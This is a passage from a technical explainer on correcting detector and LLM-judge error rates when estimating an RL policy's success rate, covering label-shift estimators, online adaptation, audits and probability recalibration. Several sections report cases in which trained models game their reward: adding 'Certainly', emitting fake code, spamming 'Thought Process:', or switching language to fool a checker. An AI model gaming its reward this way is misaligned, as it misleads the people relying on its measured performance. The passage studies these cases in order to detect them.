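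For a detector with two verdicts, the test compares two acceptance rates. If the policy's success rate rises from 30% to 40%, the running detector's acceptance rate rises from 34% to 42%. With 400 episodes in each batch, a test at the 5% significance level would miss the change about a third of the time. The weak detector's acceptance rate would rise only from 46% to 48%, and the test would miss the change nine times out of ten.

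The success rate is supposed to change during training, so the alarm is more useful for a policy that should be stable, such as the fixed one whose success at hanging an oven mitt dropped during the day. A moved camera can also set off the alarm, because the test detects any change that alters the detector's outputs. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the detector only after an alarm if changes are rare, because an unnecessary correction may make the detector worse.

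### Impossible estimates and small samples

The formula can return a success rate below 0 or above 1. If the example detector accepts 32 of 400 episodes, the estimate is (0.08 − 0.10) / 0.80 = −0.025. Negative estimates are not unusual early in training. At a true success rate of 5%, with error rates measured on 100 episodes per class, the chance of one is roughly 12%.

When reporting one batch, an engineer can reasonably replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. Any averaging across batches should come before this clipping. Clipping each batch first raises the negative estimates to 0 but leaves the estimates that are too high, so the average is too high when successes are rare. Lipton and colleagues also clip negative weights to 0 when they retrain a classifier, because a negative weight would make the training loss fall as the classifier's errors grew. Clipping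 is not enough when an estimate is far outside the range, because the detector's error rates have probably changed, as when a detector with a TPR of 0.90 accepts 97% of a large batch.

Scores can replace verdicts in the same formula:

p = (mean score of the batch − mean score of failures) / (mean score of successes − mean score of failures)

Estimating the success rate from the mean score helps when a strict threshold rejects almost everything. Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.85, but its scores average 0.40 on successes and 0.10 on failures. It may accept almost nothing, yet a mean score of 0.19 in a new batch gives an estimated success rate of (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.30. The scores only have to be higher on average for successes. They don't have to be accurate probabilities, as they do for expectation-maximisation, another way to estimate the success rate.

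With few labels, the estimated confusion matrix can be close to one that has no inverse, and the weights can then be wildly wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, reduce this risk by penalising large estimated shifts. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no shift, and choose

θ̂ = the θ that minimises ‖C · θ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖

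where b is the target's verdict shares minus the source's, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in the confusion matrix. The final weights are 1 + λ · θ̂, with λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0 ignores the estimated shift, and a λ of 1 applies it in full. Their error bound does not require a minimum number of labelled examples.

For the running detector, the penalty leaves the estimate at 0.30 if Δ is below 0.4, the smallest singular value, and returns it to the source success rate of 0.50 if Δ is above 0.4.

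Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also derive a rule for when to trust the weights, based on the largest shift the user expects. If that is the shift in the running example and there are 200 labelled episodes, the rule requires about 30 unlabelled episodes for that example's detector and about 3,600 for the weak one. These figures leave out logarithmic factors.

In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 source images and five rare digits, ignoring the weights gave the best classifier when there were very few target images. Partial weights were best for 10 to 500 target images and full weights for more than 1,000. On larger sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the regularised estimates were better than BBSE's by varying amounts, but training without weights sometimes gave a better classifier than either. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for methods that handle changing class shares, uses the regularised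 version as its default estimator.

Pulling the estimate towards the source success rate is questionable when the policy is learning. If the source success rate is 50% and the policy has reached 90%, the penalty pulls the estimate in the wrong direction. The estimate from the previous batch would be a more natural starting point, though its errors would carry over into the new estimate.

### Following a policy as it learns

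Everything so far assumes that the success rate stays constant while the engineer collects the batch. A learning policy changes between episodes, so a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy but includes older episodes from a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues pointed out this trade-off and left it for later work.

A simple calculation shows how severe it can be. Suppose the success rate rises by r per episode, and the engineer uses the latest W episodes. On average these are W/2 episodes old, so the estimate is too low by about r · W/2. The standard error from the verdicts is s/√W, where s = √(a(1 − a))/J. The expected squared error is smallest at

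W = (2s²/r²)^(1/3)

The success rate of Zhai and colleagues' robot policy rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes, or 0.3 percentage points per episode. At that rate, the best window for the running detector is about 44 episodes. The estimate then lags by about 7 percentage points and has a standard error of 9 points, even if TPR and FPR are known exactly. If the policy learned ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 200 episodes, and the total error would fall by only about half. The problem is smaller for a language model that produces 1,000 independent responses before each update, because a single batch gives a standard error of about 2 points.

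The best window depends on how fast the policy learns, which the engineer doesn't know in advance. Algorithms for online label shift, in which class shares keep changing as unlabelled data arrive, try to adapt without this knowledge. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that even one verdict gives an unbiased estimate of the current class shares. For the running detector, an accepted episode gives an estimated success rate of (1 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1.125, and a rejected one gives (0 − 0.10)/0.80 = −0.125. Neither value is a possible success rate, but the average of these estimates over many episodes is correct.

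Wu and colleagues feed these estimates into standard online learning methods that reweight the classifier's outputs. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the algorithm's average error and that of the best single reweighting for the whole run, chosen with hindsight. The regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The proof for their gradient method assumes that the loss is convex, which they found only approximately true in practice.

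Their simulation of a steady shift from one mix of image classes to another is the most similar to a policy that is still learning. Without adaptation, the classifier's error was 11.63%. Adapting to the estimated class shares averaged over the latest 100 examples reduced it to 10.19%, and averaging over 1,000 reduced it to 9.52%. But on computer science papers in 23 categories, a window of 100 raised the error from 27.21% to 30.14%, because estimating 23 shares from 100 papers adds too much noise. Averaging over the entire history lowered it to 25.62%. Short windows should be less harmful for a success detector, which has only one share to estimate.

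The best fixed reweighting is a weak benchmark when a policy goes from 5% success to 90%, because no single correction suits both ends. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses dynamic regret, which is the algorithm's excess loss over the best model for each round. The algorithm runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more influence to those that perform well. The bound on its total regret grows as V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds and V is the sum of the changes in all class shares over the run. The algorithm doesn't need V as an input. When a success rate only rises, V is at most 2, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

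Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, reach a similar guarantee in a way that suits existing detectors better. Their algorithm tracks the class shares separately and reweights the outputs of a fixed classifier, which can be of any type. To track the shares, it averages the single-episode estimates over long stretches when the shares change slowly and over short ones when they change quickly. Its dynamic regret is at most of the order of

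T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) + √T / σ

for two classes, apart from logarithmic factors. Here σ comes from the error rates within each class and equals J for the running detector. Dividing the first term by T gives an average error that grows with the cube root of the speed of change, just as in the calculation with a fixed window. The algorithm achieves this without being told the speed. In their experiments, Baby and colleagues often improved accuracy by 1 to 3% over earlier methods.

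All three guarantees require TPR and FPR to stay constant. Baby and colleagues also assume that both are known exactly, which they justify only when the number of rounds is at most on the order of the square root of the number of labelled examples. If the policy learns to fool the detector, even an algorithm that adapts quickly will count the extra false positives as a rise in the success rate.

### The same correction for language-model judges

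Researchers who evaluate language models often report the share of answers a judge accepts as if it were the share that is correct, and they have recently begun using the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct this. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the acceptance rate almost never contained the true success rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

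They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two models gave the better answer in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on such pairs. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure a judge's error rates than to label test answers directly, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled answers. If the judge's two error rates are equal and the number of labels is large, the correction has lower variance than direct labelling for success rates within √(1/2 − 1/(4J²)) of one half. For the running detector, this range is 17% to 83%. If J is below about 0.71, the correction never has the lower variance.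 None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for lower variance, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

#### Prediction-powered inference

The main rival to the Rogan–Gladen estimator is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the acceptance rate by the judge's average error on labelled examples:

estimate = acceptance rate on the target − (acceptance rate on the labelled set − success rate on the labelled set)

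Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples when the labelled examples are a random sample of the target. With 400 unlabelled episodes and 200 randomly labelled ones at a success rate of 30%, the standard error for the running detector would be 0.032 with prediction-powered inference and 0.040 with Rogan–Gladen. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, adjusts the weight given to the detector's verdicts and can reduce the variance further.

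Prediction-powered inference loses this advantage if the labels come from an earlier stage of training. Under label shift, its bias is (1 − J) times the difference between the source and target success rates. In the running example, the detector's false positives and false negatives cancel out on the balanced source data, so the correction is zero and the estimates would be the uncorrected acceptance rates of 14%, 34% and 82% at the three stages. When Lee and colleagues changed only the labelled set's success rate in a simulation, prediction-powered inference became biased and the Rogan–Gladen estimator did not. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a team that labels a fresh sample from the current policy, and Rogan–Gladen is better for a team that has only old labels.

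When a team has only a few fresh labels, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) choose the success rate, TPR and FPR that together best explain the labelled and unlabelled data, but restrict TPR and FPR to ranges that the labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. Applying the method separately to answers grouped by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

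#### Reusing labels across models

The Rogan–Gladen estimator lets a team measure a judge's error rates once and use them for many models, but only if the judge makes the same errors on each model's answers. If TPR and FPR differ from their measured values by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, the estimate is wrong by

[ p · ΔTPR + (1 − p) · ΔFPR ] / J

If the running detector's FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.15 when the true success rate is 5%, the estimate rises from 5% to 11%. With a J of 0.2, the same increase in FPR would raise the estimate by 24 percentage points.

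*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points). This was worse than the uncorrected acceptance rates, which put Gemma 13 points behind. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points rather than 4.8.

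On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. Estimates based on shared labels still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, but says a small difference does not guarantee that sharing labels is safe.

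Early and late versions of a policy can differ as much as two separate models, so the same danger applies to a reward curve corrected with one old set of labels. The danger is greatest for detectors with a small J. Even with correct error rates, the corrected estimate isn't always more accurate than the raw acceptance rate, as Matthias Greiner showed for disease surveys in 2003. At a success rate of 50%, the acceptance rate of the detector in the running example happens to be unbiased, with a standard error of 0.025 in a batch of 400. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.041.

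#### Judges that always give the same verdict

No correction can recover a success rate from a judge that gives every episode the same verdict, whether pass or fail. Its TPR and FPR are equal, so J is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an automated assistant that took orders for a coffee brand. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. From the pass rate alone, a team could not have told whether the assistant was excellent or the check was useless.

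An acceptance rate of zero is informative about the policy only if labelled data show that the detector accepts real successes. If a detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR close to zero accepts none of 400 episodes, the policy almost certainly fails nearly every time, provided the error rates have not changed. The detector in the running example has an FPR of 0.10 and would accept about 40 episodes even if all 400 failed, so if it accepts none, its error rates must have changed.

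Another output of the same judge may still help. In a later set of 220 conversations, the coffee assistant's check again passed everything, but the language model behind it had written notes about suspected bugs for 125 of them. The software that issued the verdicts ignored those notes. If the notes were more common in defective conversations than in sound ones, a team could measure how often they appear in each kind on labelled conversations, then use the same formula to estimate the defect rate from the notes.

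## Checking whether successes and failures still look the same

Every estimate so far assumes label shift, under which TPR and FPR stay at the values engineers measured on labelled data. This assumption can fail if training changes what the policy's successes and failures look like.

### Training that leaves both classes unchanged

Consider a single starting condition, such as one prompt, and let π(e) be the probability that the policy produces episode e. Suppose training makes every success k times as likely relative to every failure:

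successes: π′(e) = k · π(e) / Z

failures: π′(e) = π(e) / Z

The constant Z = k · p + (1 − p) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new success rate is k · p / Z, so the distribution within the successes is

π′(e | success) = (k · π(e) / Z) / (k · p / Z) = π(e) / p = π(e | success)

Both k and Z cancel, and the same happens for failures, so this kind of training produces pure label shift. If k is 10 and the policy starts at 30% success, it reaches 81%. The running detector then accepts 75% of the policy's episodes, and BBSE estimates the success rate correctly, at 81%.

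A language model can come close to this ideal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses policies that learn to copy the actions they took in successful episodes. A language model chooses every piece of its response, so exact copying reproduces the distribution of its successful responses. A robot doesn't choose the results of its actions, so copying can change the mix of its failures. Suppose it uses a firm grip and a loose grip equally often, and they succeed 80% and 40% of the time. Copying the successful episodes raises the share of firm grips to two thirds and the success rate from 60% to 67%. Firm grips now account for 40% of the failures instead of 25%. If the detector is worse at spotting failures with a firm grip, its FPR rises, even though the robot learned from true outcomes.

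Gradient-based training adds another departure. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, consider a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response to a prompt. If two accepted responses have probabilities π₁ and π₂, then

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) · (1 − a)

The more common response becomes more likely relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward. For two rejected responses, the same derivation gives −a · (π₁ − π₂), so the more common failure shrinks faster. Successes therefore become more uniform and failures more varied. A policy that can fold a sock in two good ways may end up using only one, and TPR will change if the detector recognises that fold better than the other.

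### Rewarding the verdict instead of the outcome

A larger problem is that training rewards the policy for every episode the detector accepts, so failures that the detector wrongly accepts also become more likely. The table shows the detector from the running example before training, when the success rate is 30%, and after training has multiplied the ratio of accepted to rejected episodes by ten.

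| Share of all episodes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted successes | 27% | 66.5% |
| Rejected successes | 3% | 0.7% |
| Accepted failures | 7% | 17.2% |
| Rejected failures | 63% | 15.5% |

The true success rate rises to 0.67 and the acceptance rate to 0.84. The detector now accepts over half of the remaining failures, so its FPR has risen from 0.10 to 0.53. Its TPR has risen from 0.90 to 0.99. BBSE with the old FPR and TPR gives an estimated success rate of 0.92.

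This idealised calculation assumes one starting condition, a detector that always gives the same episode the same verdict, and an update that depends only on the verdict. But it does describe the best possible policy under a common training objective, which combines the reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Li and colleagues give the standard proof that this policy multiplies the odds of each accepted response against any rejected one by e^(1/β), and leaves the odds between any two accepted responses unchanged. A β of 0.43 gives the factor of ten.

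Precision stays at 79% in this calculation, no matter how long the policy trains. The policy's success rate can't rise above 79% either, because in the limit the policy produces only episodes that the detector accepts. This limit would not exist if the detector made its errors at random in every round.

The calculation describes covariate shift. The update depends on an episode only through its record, so an episode with a given record is as likely to be a success as before. The right estimate would then use the success rates among accepted and rejected episodes from when the policy succeeded 30% of the time: 0.84 × 0.79 + 0.16 × 0.045 = 0.67. Real training follows neither label shift nor covariate shift exactly. An engineer with labels from earlier in the same run can calculate both estimates, and a gap as wide as 67% to 92% is a good reason to collect new labels.

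### A changing mix of easy and hard tasks

TPR and FPR can also change when label shift holds on every task. Suppose half of a policy's tasks are easy and half are hard. The detector's FPR is 0.10 on both, but its TPR is 0.98 on easy tasks and 0.70 on hard ones. At first the policy solves 50% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, so nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks and the overall TPR is 0.95. Later it solves 95% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. More of its successes now come from hard tasks, so the overall TPR drops to 0.87. Using the early rates, BBSE estimates a success rate of 70%, when the true rate is 77.5%. The estimate is too low here, whereas rewarding false positives makes it too high.

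Differences in TPR of this size are realistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge answers without seeing the correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on a hard problem they could reject a correct answer because their own was wrong. FPR showed no consistent relationship with difficulty.

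Pooling tasks can change precision too. In an environment that Li and colleagues built, the share of accepted answers that were wrong would rise by 5.7 percentage points across all prompts combined, even though it stayed constant on each prompt. The prompts whose accepted answers were most often wrong started with low acceptance rates, and they contributed more of the accepted answers as those rates rose.

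The remedy is to measure TPR and FPR separately for each task or difficulty level, estimate each group's success rate, and average the results. In the example with easy and hard tasks, this recovers 95% and 60% exactly. Each group needs its own labelled successes and failures, so a team may only have enough labels for two or three broad groups.

### Error rates as policies improve

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest comparison of detectors across policies of different strength. They had 15 language models answer problems and had each model judge the answers from all 15. The problems comprised 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. Judges caught a much smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B (an FPR of 0.32) but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models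 tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

If the judge's TPR were 0.95 throughout, a team that had measured the judge's FPR on the weaker model's answers would estimate a 90% success rate for a policy like the stronger model when the true rate was 50%. But these were separate models, not stages of one training run, and reinforcement learning may change a model's errors less than switching models does.

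Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tracked the rates within single runs. They trained two small language models on decimal addition and subtraction problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each step used 256 responses, and with a perfect checker the success rate rose from about 20% to 90% over 500 steps. They then introduced specific errors into the checker and compared its results with the true answers throughout training.

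One faulty checker accepted any wrong answer close enough to the right one. Its false positive rate (FPR) rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its true success rate levelled off. Other checkers accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The model earned the "Certainly" reward by adding the word to the start of its usual working, but for "python" it wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number.

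The FPR at the start of training did not predict the damage. When Egashira and colleagues let the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the outcome was worse, especially for the larger model. TPR also changed during training. For a checker that rejected all correct answers in English, TPR started near zero and rose quickly as one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language-detection software with repetitive English words.

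Policies also discover errors that researchers did not plant. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it. In a medical task, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge, but showed no such trend under a strong one.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a much more stable detector. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and outputs a probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on mathematics problems. Over all 25,600 training responses, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074. The mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true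 success rate for the whole run, with no sign that the policy had learned to fool the judge. (Both authors work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, and they ran each setting once.)

The same judge did worse in a separate run on 1,758 hard problems. Its mean probability was 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct, and it accepted 65% of the correct ones. But the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. In both runs, its probabilities were off in the direction expected under label shift. About 36% of the calibration answers were correct, so its probabilities should be too low when more than that are correct and too high when fewer are.

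#### Why the results differ

One reason is that the policies improved by different amounts. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard test, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3. If a policy improved that much through the verdict reweighting above, the running detector's FPR would rise only from 0.10 to about 0.13. Egashira and colleagues' perfect-checker runs multiplied the odds by 36. Making accepted episodes 36 times as likely would raise the FPR from 0.10 to 0.80. A short run with a small improvement is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stay reliable through a long one.

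The errors also have to be ones that the policy can learn to produce. A model can add a word to every response, but it can't easily exploit a gap in the tests for one particular program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined gaps like this, and the share of episodes that earned a false reward stayed flat during training. Even when that share is flat, the FPR rises if failures become rarer. For example, if false positives stay at 9% of episodes while the success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the FPR rises from 18% to 30% without the policy exploiting any errors.

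Li and colleagues isolated this factor in a tiny transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem in every condition, so its FPR over the possible answers was always the same. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut the average share of accepted answers that were wrong from 12.8% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. With GRPO, this share rose by 66 percentage points. Problems share the model's parameters, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, while rejections on other problems make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference between the two conditions disappeared. It isn't known whether large language models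 behave the same way.

### Tests that need no new labels

With only two verdicts, BBSE solves one equation for one unknown. Some success rate fits any acceptance rate between FPR and TPR perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the label shift assumption. No success rate can explain an acceptance rate below FPR or above TPR, but checking for this misses many violations. In the reweighting calculation, the acceptance rate is 0.84, inside the detector's range of 0.10 to 0.90. Accepted episodes would have to become about 17 times as likely before the acceptance rate left that range, and by then BBSE would report 100% success when the truth was 72%. A detector that accepts every real success has a TPR of 1, so its acceptance rate can never exceed it.

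Scores contain more information. Under label shift, the histogram of scores in a new batch must be a mixture of the histograms for successes and for failures, and only the success rate can vary. The table uses invented scores for the detector from the running example, with a threshold of 0.5, and applies the tenfold reweighting.

| Score | Successes | Failures | New batch | Best-fitting mixture |
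|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 2% | 60% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30% | 8% | 36% | 27% |
| Above 0.75 | 60% | 2% | 48% | 53% |

The best fit, with a success rate of 88%, is poor. The new batch has more scores just above the threshold than the fit predicts, and fewer just below it. A chi-square test comparing the observed and expected counts has two degrees of freedom here, because the four shares must sum to 1 and estimating the success rate removes one more. With 400 episodes and exact histograms for the two classes, the test at the 5% level would detect the misfit about 99% of the time. If the histograms came from only 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the test would have to allow for their noise and would detect the misfit little more than half the time.

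A kernel test, which Lipton and colleagues include in an appendix, applies the same idea to richer data. Under label shift, source episodes weighted by the BBSE weights should have the same distribution as the target episodes, and the test measures how far apart the two samples are without binning them. It can compare whole records or the detector's internal features, so it may detect a new kind of failure that leaves the scores unchanged. It may also be triggered by irrelevant changes, such as different lighting.

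A second detector is often the easiest check. Suppose a team has one with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 that it never uses as a reward, and whose errors are unrelated to the first detector's. After the tenfold reweighting, the second detector would accept 60% of episodes. That gives an estimated success rate of 67%, while the first detector's estimate is 92%. The check depends on the two detectors making different errors, and language-model judges may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

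Passing these tests does not establish label shift. Suppose half of a policy's failures change so that their scores are distributed exactly like those of successes. At a true success rate of 30%, the histogram then fits a success rate of 65% perfectly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. For a detector that accepts all correct responses, they compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both worlds, and any alarm based on that record alone would go off equally often in each. The proof allows any assignment of correctness compatible with the verdicts, so it does not rule out tests that add old labels and an assumption such as label shift. But if that assumption is in doubt,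 someone has to check whether the accepted episodes really succeeded.

### Auditing with fresh labels

An audit labels a random sample of the policy's recent episodes. Sampling accepted and rejected episodes separately makes sure that there are enough of each. Let s₁ be the share of labelled accepted episodes that really succeeded (the precision), and s₀ the share of labelled rejected episodes that did. With the acceptance rate a from the whole batch:

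p = a · s₁ + (1 − a) · s₀

TPR = a · s₁ / p

FPR = a · (1 − s₁) / (1 − p)

Suppose a team audits the policy after the tenfold reweighting, when the acceptance rate is 0.84. It labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected episodes, and finds 79 successes among the accepted ones and 5 among the rejected ones. The formulas give a success rate of 0.67, a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.54. The standard errors are about 0.03 for the success rate and 0.05 for the FPR, so the audit clearly contradicts both the BBSE estimate of 0.92 and the old FPR of 0.10.

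Detecting a breach this large takes far fewer labels. If the old rates still held, an acceptance rate of 0.84 would imply that 99% of accepted episodes were real successes. The team could label 20 accepted episodes and raise an alarm if two or more had failed. This test would raise a false alarm 1.5% of the time and catch this breach 94% of the time.

Detecting a smaller change takes more labels, and the number depends on the success rate. The next table shows how many random labels are needed to detect a change in one error rate with 80% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The calculation treats the old TPR and FPR and the current acceptance rate as exactly known, so real audits need somewhat more labels.

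| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| BBSE estimate if FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.20 | 17% | 39% | 91% |
| Accepted episodes to label | about 10 | about 30 | about 480 |
| BBSE estimate if TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | 4% | 26% | 79% |
| Rejected episodes to label | about 1,000 | about 130 | about 10 |

Early in training, a doubled FPR more than triples the estimated success rate, and ten labels are enough to detect the doubling. Late in training, finding an error of one percentage point would take about 480 labels, which is hardly worth the effort. A team with a fixed labelling budget should therefore label mostly accepted episodes early and shift towards rejected ones as the success rate rises. It should still check some accepted episodes late in training, because 20 labels are enough to catch an exploit that has spread through most of the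 policy's behaviour.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Two audits can show that the rates changed but not when, and the second comes too late to correct the run. In the arithmetic experiments, the false positive rate rose from a low value to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, so an audit every 100 steps would have missed the whole rise. Auditing every 10 steps, or whenever the acceptance rate has moved by 10 percentage points, would be safer, but frequent audits produce more false alarms. Over 20 audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if each audit is tested at the 5% level and 18% at the 1% level. An alarm can trigger a second, larger sample before anyone stops the run.

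The people who label the episodes need better evidence than the detector has. Someone who sees the same overhead photograph of a Z-folded sock may make the same mistake as the detector, and the audit would then confirm a false positive. Labelers could inspect the object itself or use another camera for a robot task, and run a larger set of tests for code. Recording the task with each label also helps, since an average over all tasks can hide one on which the policy has learned to produce failures that the detector marks as successes.

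An audit before training can find some weaknesses. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang sampled programs from the starting model and looked for any that passed the ordinary tests but failed stricter tests. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 samples per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false rewards. But counting errors does not show which ones a policy will learn to exploit. In a multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. After training, the model was up to 38 points more accurate when the repair removed the wrong answer that all problems shared than when it removed scattered ones.

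Audit labels can also be used to train the policy. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and added a correction that made the wrong ones less likely, 95.2% of responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised this only to 97.2%. The task was artificial and had a single, very common exploit, so auditing a quarter may not be enough when there are many rare ones. A team that doesn't want to change how the policy is trained can use the same labels to retrain the detector.

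## Adjusting probabilities and thresholds to the new success rate

If a policy's success rate changes but successes and failures each look the same as before, a short formula converts the detector's scores to the new rate without retraining.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an episode with record x succeeded are the product of two ratios. In the source data, where the success rate is p_S, they are:

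P_S(success | x) / P_S(failure | x) = [P(x | success) / P(x | failure)] · [p_S / (1 − p_S)]

The target odds have the same form, with the target success rate p_T in place of p_S. Label shift leaves the ratio P(x | success) / P(x | failure) unchanged, so dividing the target equation by the source equation cancels it. The result is the prior correction:

target odds = source odds × [p_T / (1 − p_T)] / [p_S / (1 − p_S)]

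In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) adjust the probabilities for any number of classes by multiplying each class's probability by its importance weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Elkan (2001) proved the two-class version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

When the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the odds that an ambiguous photograph of folded socks shows a success are multiplied by 9, from 1/3 to 3. Odds of 3 equal a probability of 75%, the same as found earlier.

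For a score of 0.85 from a detector trained at 50% success, the same calculation gives very different probabilities at the three stages of training. The last column shows the score an episode needs for its actual chance of success to be 0.85.

| True success rate | Real meaning of a score of 0.85 | Score needed for a real certainty of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.991 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
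| 90% | 0.98 | 0.39 |

How certain a team should be before accepting an episode depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If correct verdicts do no harm, Elkan's rule is to accept an episode when its probability of success is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the harm done by a false positive and a false negative. PAKT's threshold of 0.85 therefore suits a team that considers a false positive about 5.7 times as harmful as a false negative. The rule applies to the corrected probability, because a fixed threshold on the raw score corresponds to a different ratio of C_FP to C_FN at each stage of training.

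### Estimating the success rate from the scores

The correction needs the current success rate, which can come from BBSE or from an audit. Saerens and colleagues found a way to get it from the scores themselves, using expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variables are the true outcomes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the source success rate as the first estimate.
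2. Correct every score in the new batch to the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a detector trained at 50% success gives four new episodes the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimated success rate starts at 50%, so the first correction leaves the scores unchanged, and the next estimate is their average, 0.45. Correcting to 0.45 multiplies the odds of every score by 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The scores become 0.88, 0.55, 0.17 and 0.08, which average 0.42. The next two rounds give 0.40 and 0.39, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.38.

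A plain average of the scores stays too close to the source success rate because every ambiguous score still reflects it. Each round removes part of that influence. The final estimate is the success rate q under which the batch's scores are most likely, the one that maximises

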